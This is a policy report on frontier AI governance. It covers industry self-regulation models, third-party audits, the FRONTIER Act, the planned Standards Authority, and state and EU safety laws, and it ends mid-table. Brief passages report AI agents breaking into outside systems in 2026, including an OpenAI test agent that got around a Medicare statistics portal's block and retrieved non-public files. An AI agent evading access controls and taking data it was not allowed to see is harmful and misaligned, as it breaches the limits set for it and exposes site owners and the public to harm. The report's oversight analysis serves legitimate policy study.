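Suppose a broker puts a retired customer's savings into a risky fund because it pays a high commission. FINRA can fine the broker or ban him from working for any member firm. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A ban is serious because non-member firms generally cannot sell shares to the public.

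In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, a private body, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because such an expulsion was probably unconstitutional. AI companies plan to create a body on the FINRA model, and it would also need government oversight for any power to close a business.

Compulsory membership prevents adverse selection, because bad firms cannot stay out and good firms cannot leave. But it also makes FINRA's effect hard to measure, since there are no comparable firms outside it. The evidence is mixed. Between 2005 and 2015, about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering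 his enormous fraud, which the SEC missed as well. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA considered outside its authority.

### Comparing the four programmes

| Programme | Outside inspection | Real sanction | Shared damage from one firm's failure | Public regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | None at first; compulsory certification of management systems from 2005 | Expulsion, which the association had never used by the time of the early studies | Strong damage to reputation | The EPA, but it did not enforce the codes |
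| 33/50 | None, but companies had to report releases by law | None | Weak | The EPA ran the programme and promised not to treat participants differently |
| INPO | Regular visits by staff and peers | Higher premiums, pressure on managers, referral to the NRC | Very strong | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| FINRA | Regular examinations by FINRA staff | Fines, suspensions and bans | Moderate, through lost public trust | The SEC, which can overrule FINRA |

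Shared damage was not enough by itself. Chemical companies all suffered after Bhopal, yet Responsible Care's members did not clean up faster than others. Outside inspection was not enough either, at least when inspectors checked only procedures. INPO met all four conditions, and FINRA comes close. Four cases are too few to identify the most important condition, but they suggest that inspection is much more useful when someone can act on a bad result.

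People who study these programmes have reached similar conclusions. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King argues that effective programmes rely on clear and impartial checks, a forum for updating the rules, and pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, want AI companies to define their own best practices, but they also accept a role for government and cite researchers who see the most potential in combining industry rules with government oversight.

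Mueller and Yoo draw a more hopeful lesson from standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. The comparison is weaker for safety. A company has a strong reason to follow a plug standard because its product won't fit otherwise, but a developer can skip a test for biological risks and still have a product its customers like.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Frontier AI is starting to get outside inspection. The Joint Commitment calls for external auditors, and the EU's Code of Practice usually requires outside testing of models. But an auditor who checks only that controls exist would do much the same job as Responsible Care's certifiers. A better audit would include trying to get a model past the company's alarms.

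Companies can be penalised for breaking the law in the EU and California, but a company that falls short of the Joint Commitment may lose no more than the 186 companies that missed their 33/50 pledges did. Lawsuits or FTC action could increase that loss, but neither is as certain as a higher insurance premium.

One AI company's failure does some damage to the others. After models at several developers broke into outside systems in 2026, companies with no reported role in those attacks also came under pressure and signed the accord. But AI developers compete for customers, and a business worried by one developer's accident can switch to another. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, as King and Lenox point out, so they had less to gain from a competitor's trouble and could share safety improvements without giving away an advantage.

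The EU also has a regulator that can step in if voluntary measures fail, but the American federal system largely lacks one. The US government's AI testing centre cannot stop a release, so it is much closer to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) behind it than to the NRC itself.

Cooperation should be easier among frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Each can see what the others are doing, and a large developer benefits enough from the industry's reputation to pay for safety work even if others contribute less. But a body with six members may hesitate to expel one, especially one that pays a large share of its costs. Peer inspection would also be more awkward than in the nuclear industry, where an engineer from another operator could walk around a plant without learning much of commercial value. A Google engineer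 inspecting OpenAI's training systems might learn a great deal.

AI also changes much faster than the technology in the older cases. A nuclear plant can run for decades with the same reactor, so a visit every two years can catch many problems. Responsible Care certificates last three years, during which a frontier developer may release many models. Frequent automated tests could help, and slower human inspections could cover only things that change less often, such as who can overrule the safety staff.

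Measurement is probably the most serious difference between AI and these industries. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made members and non-members report the same pollution, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, but AI has no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing a disaster, and the worst harms are too rare to count. Existing scores for AI companies' pledges depend on what the companies disclosed. The EU and California have begun to require incident reports, which could give researchers better data within a few years.

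Foreign competition also limits what a national AI programme can do, because anyone can download an open-weight model from another country. Nuclear plants and brokerage firms face less of this competition. A careless reactor operator abroad cannot easily take an American plant's customers, and a foreign brokerage firm generally has to register before it can deal with the American public. Governments could require cloud companies and public agencies to use only models from developers that meet the rules, but this would not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

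## Who checks that companies comply?

In the United States and Britain, most outside checks on frontier AI companies depend on the companies' permission. Government institutes test the models that developers agree to hand over, and private auditors examine whatever their contracts allow. Americans are debating two stronger arrangements: government-licensed private verifiers, and an industry body that would set standards for its members. The EU already goes further, because the AI Act lets its AI Office demand information from developers.

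### Three questions an audit may answer

The word "audit" can mean checking whether a company followed its own safety framework, whether that framework is adequate, or whether a particular model is safe enough. A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

Northmoor, the imaginary developer in the earlier example, set its cyber threshold at a 20% success rate. To check compliance, an auditor would find out whether staff ran the promised tests and sent the results to the chief risk officer. To check adequacy, the auditor would ask whether 20% was too high, given what criminals could do with a model that succeeds that often. To check the model, an evaluator would try to get past its filter. If Northmoor had set the threshold at 90%, it could have passed the compliance check and still released a dangerous model.

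| Question | What the assessor needs to see | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Test records, internal reports, minutes of decisions, staff | Auditing, with enough AI knowledge to understand the records |
| Is the framework adequate? | The thresholds, the reasoning behind them and past test results | Risk management, and expertise in fields such as biology or hacking |
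| Is this model safe enough? | The model, including a version with few safeguards, and the company's monitoring | Hands-on testing of AI models |

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, concentrate on compliance. They describe four kinds of information that a reviewer could use:

- structural information about how the company means to govern itself, such as organisation charts and published policies;
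- procedural information about how it puts those policies into effect, such as internal reports;
- operational information about whether staff carry out the procedures, which may come from interviews;
- technical information about the models and the systems around them, such as code and monitoring tools.

The reviewer could confirm from an organisation chart that Northmoor has a chief risk officer, but would need interviews or minutes to learn whether anyone considered the officer's advice.

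Vague wording also makes compliance hard to check. Suppose a company promises in its framework to "restrict access" to model weights. A reviewer could judge that phrase directly, which leaves a lot to opinion. Or the reviewer could turn it into specific controls, such as a list of approved staff that a manager reviews every six months, and check that each one exists. The reviewer could also grade how mature the whole process is. Checking specific controls makes the result easier to repeat, but someone has to decide which controls the promise implies.

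A compliance review can be light or thorough. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues outline, a Big Four accounting firm looks at structural information, the company announces that a review took place, and nothing else has to change. In the fullest version, an accounting firm and technical experts use all four kinds of information every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The Joint Commitment sets no minimum level of access, even though an organisation chart can't show whether a company's controls work.

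Outside checks on AI companies are currently fairly light. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information by auditors. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. This scale would help buyers and regulators, who now have trouble distinguishing a review that took two weeks from one that took two years.

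Compliance reviews may change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Nobody has yet measured the effect of these reviews at an AI developer.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | Who pays | What it can see | Who learns the result | What follows a failure |
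|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Models that the developer agrees to share | The developer and parts of government; sometimes the public | Voluntary fixes |
| Private auditor chosen by the company, as under the Joint Commitment | The company | What the contract allows | The company's managers and board committee | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem; no outside penalty |
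| Licensed verifier, as in the FRONTIER Act | Probably the developer | Whatever the law and its regulations require | Presumably the developer and the Commerce Department | Government action if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Industry self-regulatory organisation, as in the plan for a Standards Authority | Probably its member companies | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

Private auditors can see the most, because a company can show its own contractor things it would never show a government or a rival, but they are in the weakest position when they find something bad. A former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment makes this point in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce,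 but the Joint Commitment leaves others to create those conditions.

### What the American and British institutes do

According to NIST, the American centre, now called CAISI, can test models in classified settings under its voluntary agreements, and experts from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This matters for weapons risks because a government laboratory might know which piece of information a weapon-maker lacks when a private evaluator does not.

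The centre also develops tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built in partnership with the centre. Many chemical processes can make either a medicine or a poison, so the questions are realistic and ambiguous instead of openly harmful. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The test's makers keep the data private so that developers cannot train models on the answers.

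The centre's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. The head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could bring the centre more attention and money, as the move's defenders say, but officials who work near the President's advisers may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous.

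Intelligence agencies run another part of the federal system. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. A model that passes a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks for access up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centres act as separate assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

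The British institute, which has a far larger budget, also relies on companies' agreement. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with companies to develop good practice that could later become formal standards, and it is particularly concerned about risks that appear while a model is still in development. This is sensible for a body with expertise but no powers, since companies may share more with a tester than with a regulator. It also means that the institute has no legal power to stop a model's release, even if a British minister learns of an alarming test result.

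On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for independent evaluation of frontier models. A new regulator would enforce the duties and the country's AI safety institute would provide technical advice, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Because the institute would not issue fines, it could stay on good terms with developers. The government has not yet published a bill or defined which companies it would cover.

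### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would make outside checks compulsory across the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This partly answers the complaint that size thresholds miss "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from that later training.

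The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending on AI, as BillTrack50 summarises them:

- A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and pay for an independent audit every year of whether it followed the framework.
- A very large frontier developer must also undergo continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, of whether its framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk.

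The bill would require checks of compliance at large companies and of adequacy only at the largest. Neither check tests a particular model directly, although a verifier could hardly judge a framework without seeing test results. The annual audits would start within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of a company's reaching the threshold. As PolicyRisk describes it, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's S.B. 53.

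The government could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. That would keep small companies outside its scope as computing gets cheaper. The bill also provides for a yearly study of the market for assessors, which could give early warning of a shortage or of a few firms taking all the work.

Fathom (2026), the organisation that has promoted licensed verifiers in several states, likes the bill because it sets a goal and lets competing verifiers choose how to test for it. The government could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. But even Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This is a large gap, because a verifier might conclude that a company's framework is too weak, and the government might have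 no strong way to make the company fix it until a disaster was close.

OpenAI supports a bill's requirement for outside audits of AI models but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Under that draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model. A legal duty to report helps evaluators because they do not have to choose between a client's wishes and the public's safety. But the draft reserves its strongest remedy for near-term catastrophes.

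As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaced that ban with a federal minimum, which would let more protective state laws stand. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change matters to companies because many wanted a federal law mainly to replace the state ones.

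The bill went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That looks optimistic, since the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it at the end of November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

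### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to let the state designate private bodies that would certify AI developers. The bill originally gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The 2025 version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol in a public register, let people report an auditor's misconduct, and restricted conflicts of interest.

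SB 813 is more ambitious than AB 1405 because it would require a designated body to decide what good safety practice is, while AB 1405 would work with whatever standard an auditor applied. AB 1405's register would cost little and would expose auditors with a financial stake in their clients, but it would not show whether an auditor knows how to test a model. The two bills could work well together, with SB 813 controlling who may certify developers and AB 1405 setting basic rules of conduct for all auditors. Both bills changed in the legislature, so companies should check the final texts for their current duties.

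### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create an industry body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wanted the US government to back a standards body funded by AI companies and modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but passing could later be required to sell a model in America. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with power to block unsafe models.

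The government-backed version stalled because the White House's draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's Chinese account of the original reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

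The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies had decided to go ahead with their AI safety group without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the group plans to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify auditors.

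The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's centre had too few resources to do this, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. SAFA's scope was also in dispute. The founders did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most open-weight developers, though SAFA would write the criteria for adding companies later. That gives three companies a lot of influence over their competitors' obligations. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

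The comparison with FINRA is weak, because SAFA as planned has neither compulsory membership nor a public regulator above it. Its strongest sanction might be to announce that a member had not complied, and that member could then leave. Certifying auditors may be its most useful function, because companies outside SAFA could also hire an auditor with a recognised qualification.

None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December 2026, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

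### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who relies on a company for fees and access has a reason to please it. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in accounting because there are so few clients. An evaluation group that loses OpenAI or Anthropic as a client may lose a large part of its work. The Associated Press notes that both companies can limit an evaluator's access or end the evaluation.

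The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published in 2013, one group of factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the second group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired can change the result of an audit. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment, and smoke is much easier to measure than a model's abilities.

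A similar scheme for AI could charge every frontier developer a fee and let a public body assign the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal comes close to this. The research centres it proposes, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, have government contracts that restrict outside work, so they rely on the government for money rather than on developers. This makes them a better check on companies than on an administration that wants a model released quickly.

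In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged a different remedy, embedded evaluators. These outsiders work inside a company with "employee-like access", a phrase quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. An evaluator who sees training runs and internal discussions as they happen could notice that staff had switched off an alarm, something a yearly visitor reading selected documents would probably miss.

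Embedding evaluators in a company improves their access more than their independence. An evaluator who works with the company's engineers every day may come to share their view of what is reasonable, and the company can still end the arrangement. OpenAI's first programme also gave evaluators much less access than employees have. Nuclear power has a stronger version, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American plant and pays their salaries itself. AI companies could move towards this by giving evaluators fixed terms and a right to publish, or to report serious problems to a regulator without the company's permission.

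### Too few assessors and no settled tests

No single profession has all the skills needed to check compliance. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and stand up to a difficult client, but few of their staff can tell whether a biology test was too easy. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research can, but they are small and have less experience of formal audits. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing the two. This is practical for a handful of developers, but each new law that requires an audit adds to the demand for the same few specialists.

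Commercial AI assessment is growing quickly in other parts of the market. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched three AI assessment schemes, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One tests whether a finished product, such as a chatbot, gives correct answers. This is useful to a bank buying the chatbot, but it does little to prepare assessors to judge whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

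Lawmakers can give the supply of accredited verifiers time to grow. A bill in the New York State Senate would let large developers use any outside verifier until 2029 and require accredited ones after that. Officials would review the rules each year in light of changes in the verifier market. Weak audits could become the accepted standard in the years before accreditation is required.

More assessors won't help much if they lack good tests. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Agents, which carry out many steps without human help, make this harder. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, but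 the agent could have made a serious mistake along the way, such as using data it had no permission to see.

Fathom proposes letting licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods. Competition could also reward the verifier with the easiest test, as Dean Ball feared in his own proposal for private oversight. A better arrangement might let verifiers choose their methods but have a government institute occasionally run its own tests on a model they had approved and compare the results. The American centre would need a much larger budget to do this regularly.

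### Confidential results

Confidentiality can prevent harm. A report on a model's biological abilities, for example, could help someone misuse them. Reviewers are also a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions that other sensitive industries use, such as reading rooms for documents and a log of every file a reviewer opens.

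A company can still publish the overall result of an audit. Homewood and colleagues suggest publishing a summary, giving a detailed report to the board and selected outsiders such as regulators, and giving a lightly redacted version to employees who sign a confidentiality agreement. The summary could state which parts of the framework the auditor checked, how much access the auditor had, whether the company complied and what it has agreed to fix, without describing how to build a weapon or steal a model.

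The auditor should write or approve that summary. Otherwise a company could announce that an independent auditor had reviewed its safety controls without disclosing that the auditor found them inadequate.

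## When have voluntary commitments become binding rules?

Voluntary AI safety commitments have become binding mainly where legislators copied what companies were already doing. California did this in 2025 by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and New York and Illinois passed similar laws. A promise can also gain legal force when a law recognises the code that contains it, when a regulator treats breaking it as deception, or when a customer writes it into a contract. But some governments have withdrawn or delayed binding rules. The United States revoked its federal reporting duties in 2025, Britain has still not introduced the frontier AI bill it announced in 2024, and Australia set aside one set of mandatory rules before deciding to write another.

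### How company frameworks became state law

Company safety frameworks began as self-regulation in 2023, and in Seoul in May 2024 the signatories promised governments that each would publish one. California's legislature was already debating a much stricter bill, S.B. 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include it.

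Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the law he signed a year later, which also covers only models trained with a very large amount of computation.

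Newsom also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that strongly emphasized transparency. The next month Wiener rewrote S.B. 53, a new bill, to require published safety protocols, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

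S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a statement that breaks the law's ban on false claims, or failing to follow its own framework. Suppose that Northmoor, the imaginary developer, promises in its framework that an outside evaluator will test every new model, then skips the test to save time. The state's attorney general can now seek a penalty, whereas before 2026 Northmoor risked bad publicity.

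However, companies still write their own frameworks and can change them. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, S.B. 53 requires it to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. This partly addresses the complaint that companies had weakened their frameworks without explanation, but it does not stop them from weakening the frameworks. In February 2026, nearly two months after S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

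Legislators also softened the bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, required reports of some kinds of incident only when they cause actual harm, and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the smallest subject to the heavier duties, and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. The penalty is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer by itself, though a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more in a later lawsuit.

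According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. The analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

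The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it much closer to California's law. They defined large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computation, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Legislators also removed the first version's whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The removal matters for enforcement because employees are often the only people who know whether a company is following its framework. California, by contrast, bars developers from silencing employees who reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking the law.

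New York's law is stricter than California's in two ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The office could use that power to specify what an adequate framework contains, which the legislature largely left to the companies.

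Illinois went furthest on outside checks. Its S.B. 315 requires a third-party assessment, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used one.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million; large computing clusters; auditors | Prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm; be able to shut the model down; yearly outside audit; report incidents within 72 hours | For serious violations, 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% | None |
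| California S.B. 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish reports on new models; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish and follow a framework; publish reports on new models; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
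| Illinois S.B. 315 | Developers of frontier models, and their outside evaluators | Publish a framework; report incidents on California's timetable; compulsory outside assessment | See the enacted text | See the enacted text |

Only public authorities can enforce these penalties in New York. A person harmed by a model cannot sue under the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but may still be able to sue for negligence.

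### When the law recognises a code

The EU's Code of Practice remains voluntary, but it explains how to meet duties that are already law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market.

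Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaking the Act's duties, ignoring a request for documents, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, which is several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

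The Act also covers more models. Its strictest duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. In May 2026, CSIS compared the two thresholds using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI. It counted three models above the American threshold and about 15 more above only the EU's. Developers often keep their operation counts secret, so the real numbers of models are probably higher.

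The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in the first four months. This is weak evidence of how strict it will be, because before fining a company it must share its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to reply. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Requests for documents would be a better early sign of enforcement, but the Commission can make them without telling the public.

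Some American laws recognise voluntary frameworks too. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk management framework or a similar one. Following such a framework is still voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow one can't use this defence.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

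In the United States, a company can also face legal action over a promise that no AI law mentions. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

Vague promises are harder to enforce under this test, since the FTC would have to show what reasonable consumers took a word such as "robust" to mean. The Joint Commitment poses another difficulty. The companies made their promises to the President, so the FTC would need to show that customers heard the promises and cared about them. This would be much easier if a company had repeated the promises in its marketing.

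The FTC has used its Section 5 power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are often voluntary promises too. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead it obtains an order that tells the company how to behave, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the two sides settled with an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Section 5 can therefore turn a vague promise into a precise legal duty, but the Facebook penalty came eight years after the settlement, and a frontier developer may replace its models many times in that period.

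The FTC inquiry that became public on 30 September 2026 could be the first large test of Section 5 on frontier AI safety. An FTC official confirmed that it covers several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It concerns how they disclose incidents and contain their models. The FTC does not seem to have filed a formal complaint yet, and an inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. If the agency decided that the companies' statements were accurate but their containment was poor, it would have to argue that their conduct was unfair, which requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

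### When a contract requires it

A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. Since the end of 2017, US Defense Department contracts have required most suppliers that handle sensitive information to meet cybersecurity requirements written by NIST, which cannot impose them itself. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims that it had misled the government about its compliance. A former employee had brought the case under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

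Contracts could do the same for AI safety, although no comparable case yet involves a frontier developer's safety framework. Baker Botts advises businesses to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers now, because it expects these subjects to shape future contracts. This route suits large buyers best, since a government department can refuse to buy a model without an audit report, while a small company usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. Contracts also mainly protect the people who sign them, so a hospital's agreement with a developer would do little for someone else harmed by the same model.

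### Australia's change of course

Australia went from a voluntary standard to a planned law in just over two years, with a reversal in between. In January 2024 the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough to prevent harm. On 5 September it published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia*. The same day, it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings.

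The government presented the voluntary standard as a way for businesses to develop practices that future laws would require, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The paper offered three ways to make the guardrails binding: amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that other laws would refer to, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a single, economy-wide Act that would cover general-purpose models, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*.

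The government then put the mandatory guardrails on hold in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). The plan relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute, though the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation became necessary (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*). In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a major reversal.

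Six months later an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. When a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, refused it some information, the agent got around the block and retrieved files that were not public. This happened early on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI said the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

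The Australian government did not learn of the breach for almost three months. Emails and messages released in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show where the time went:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
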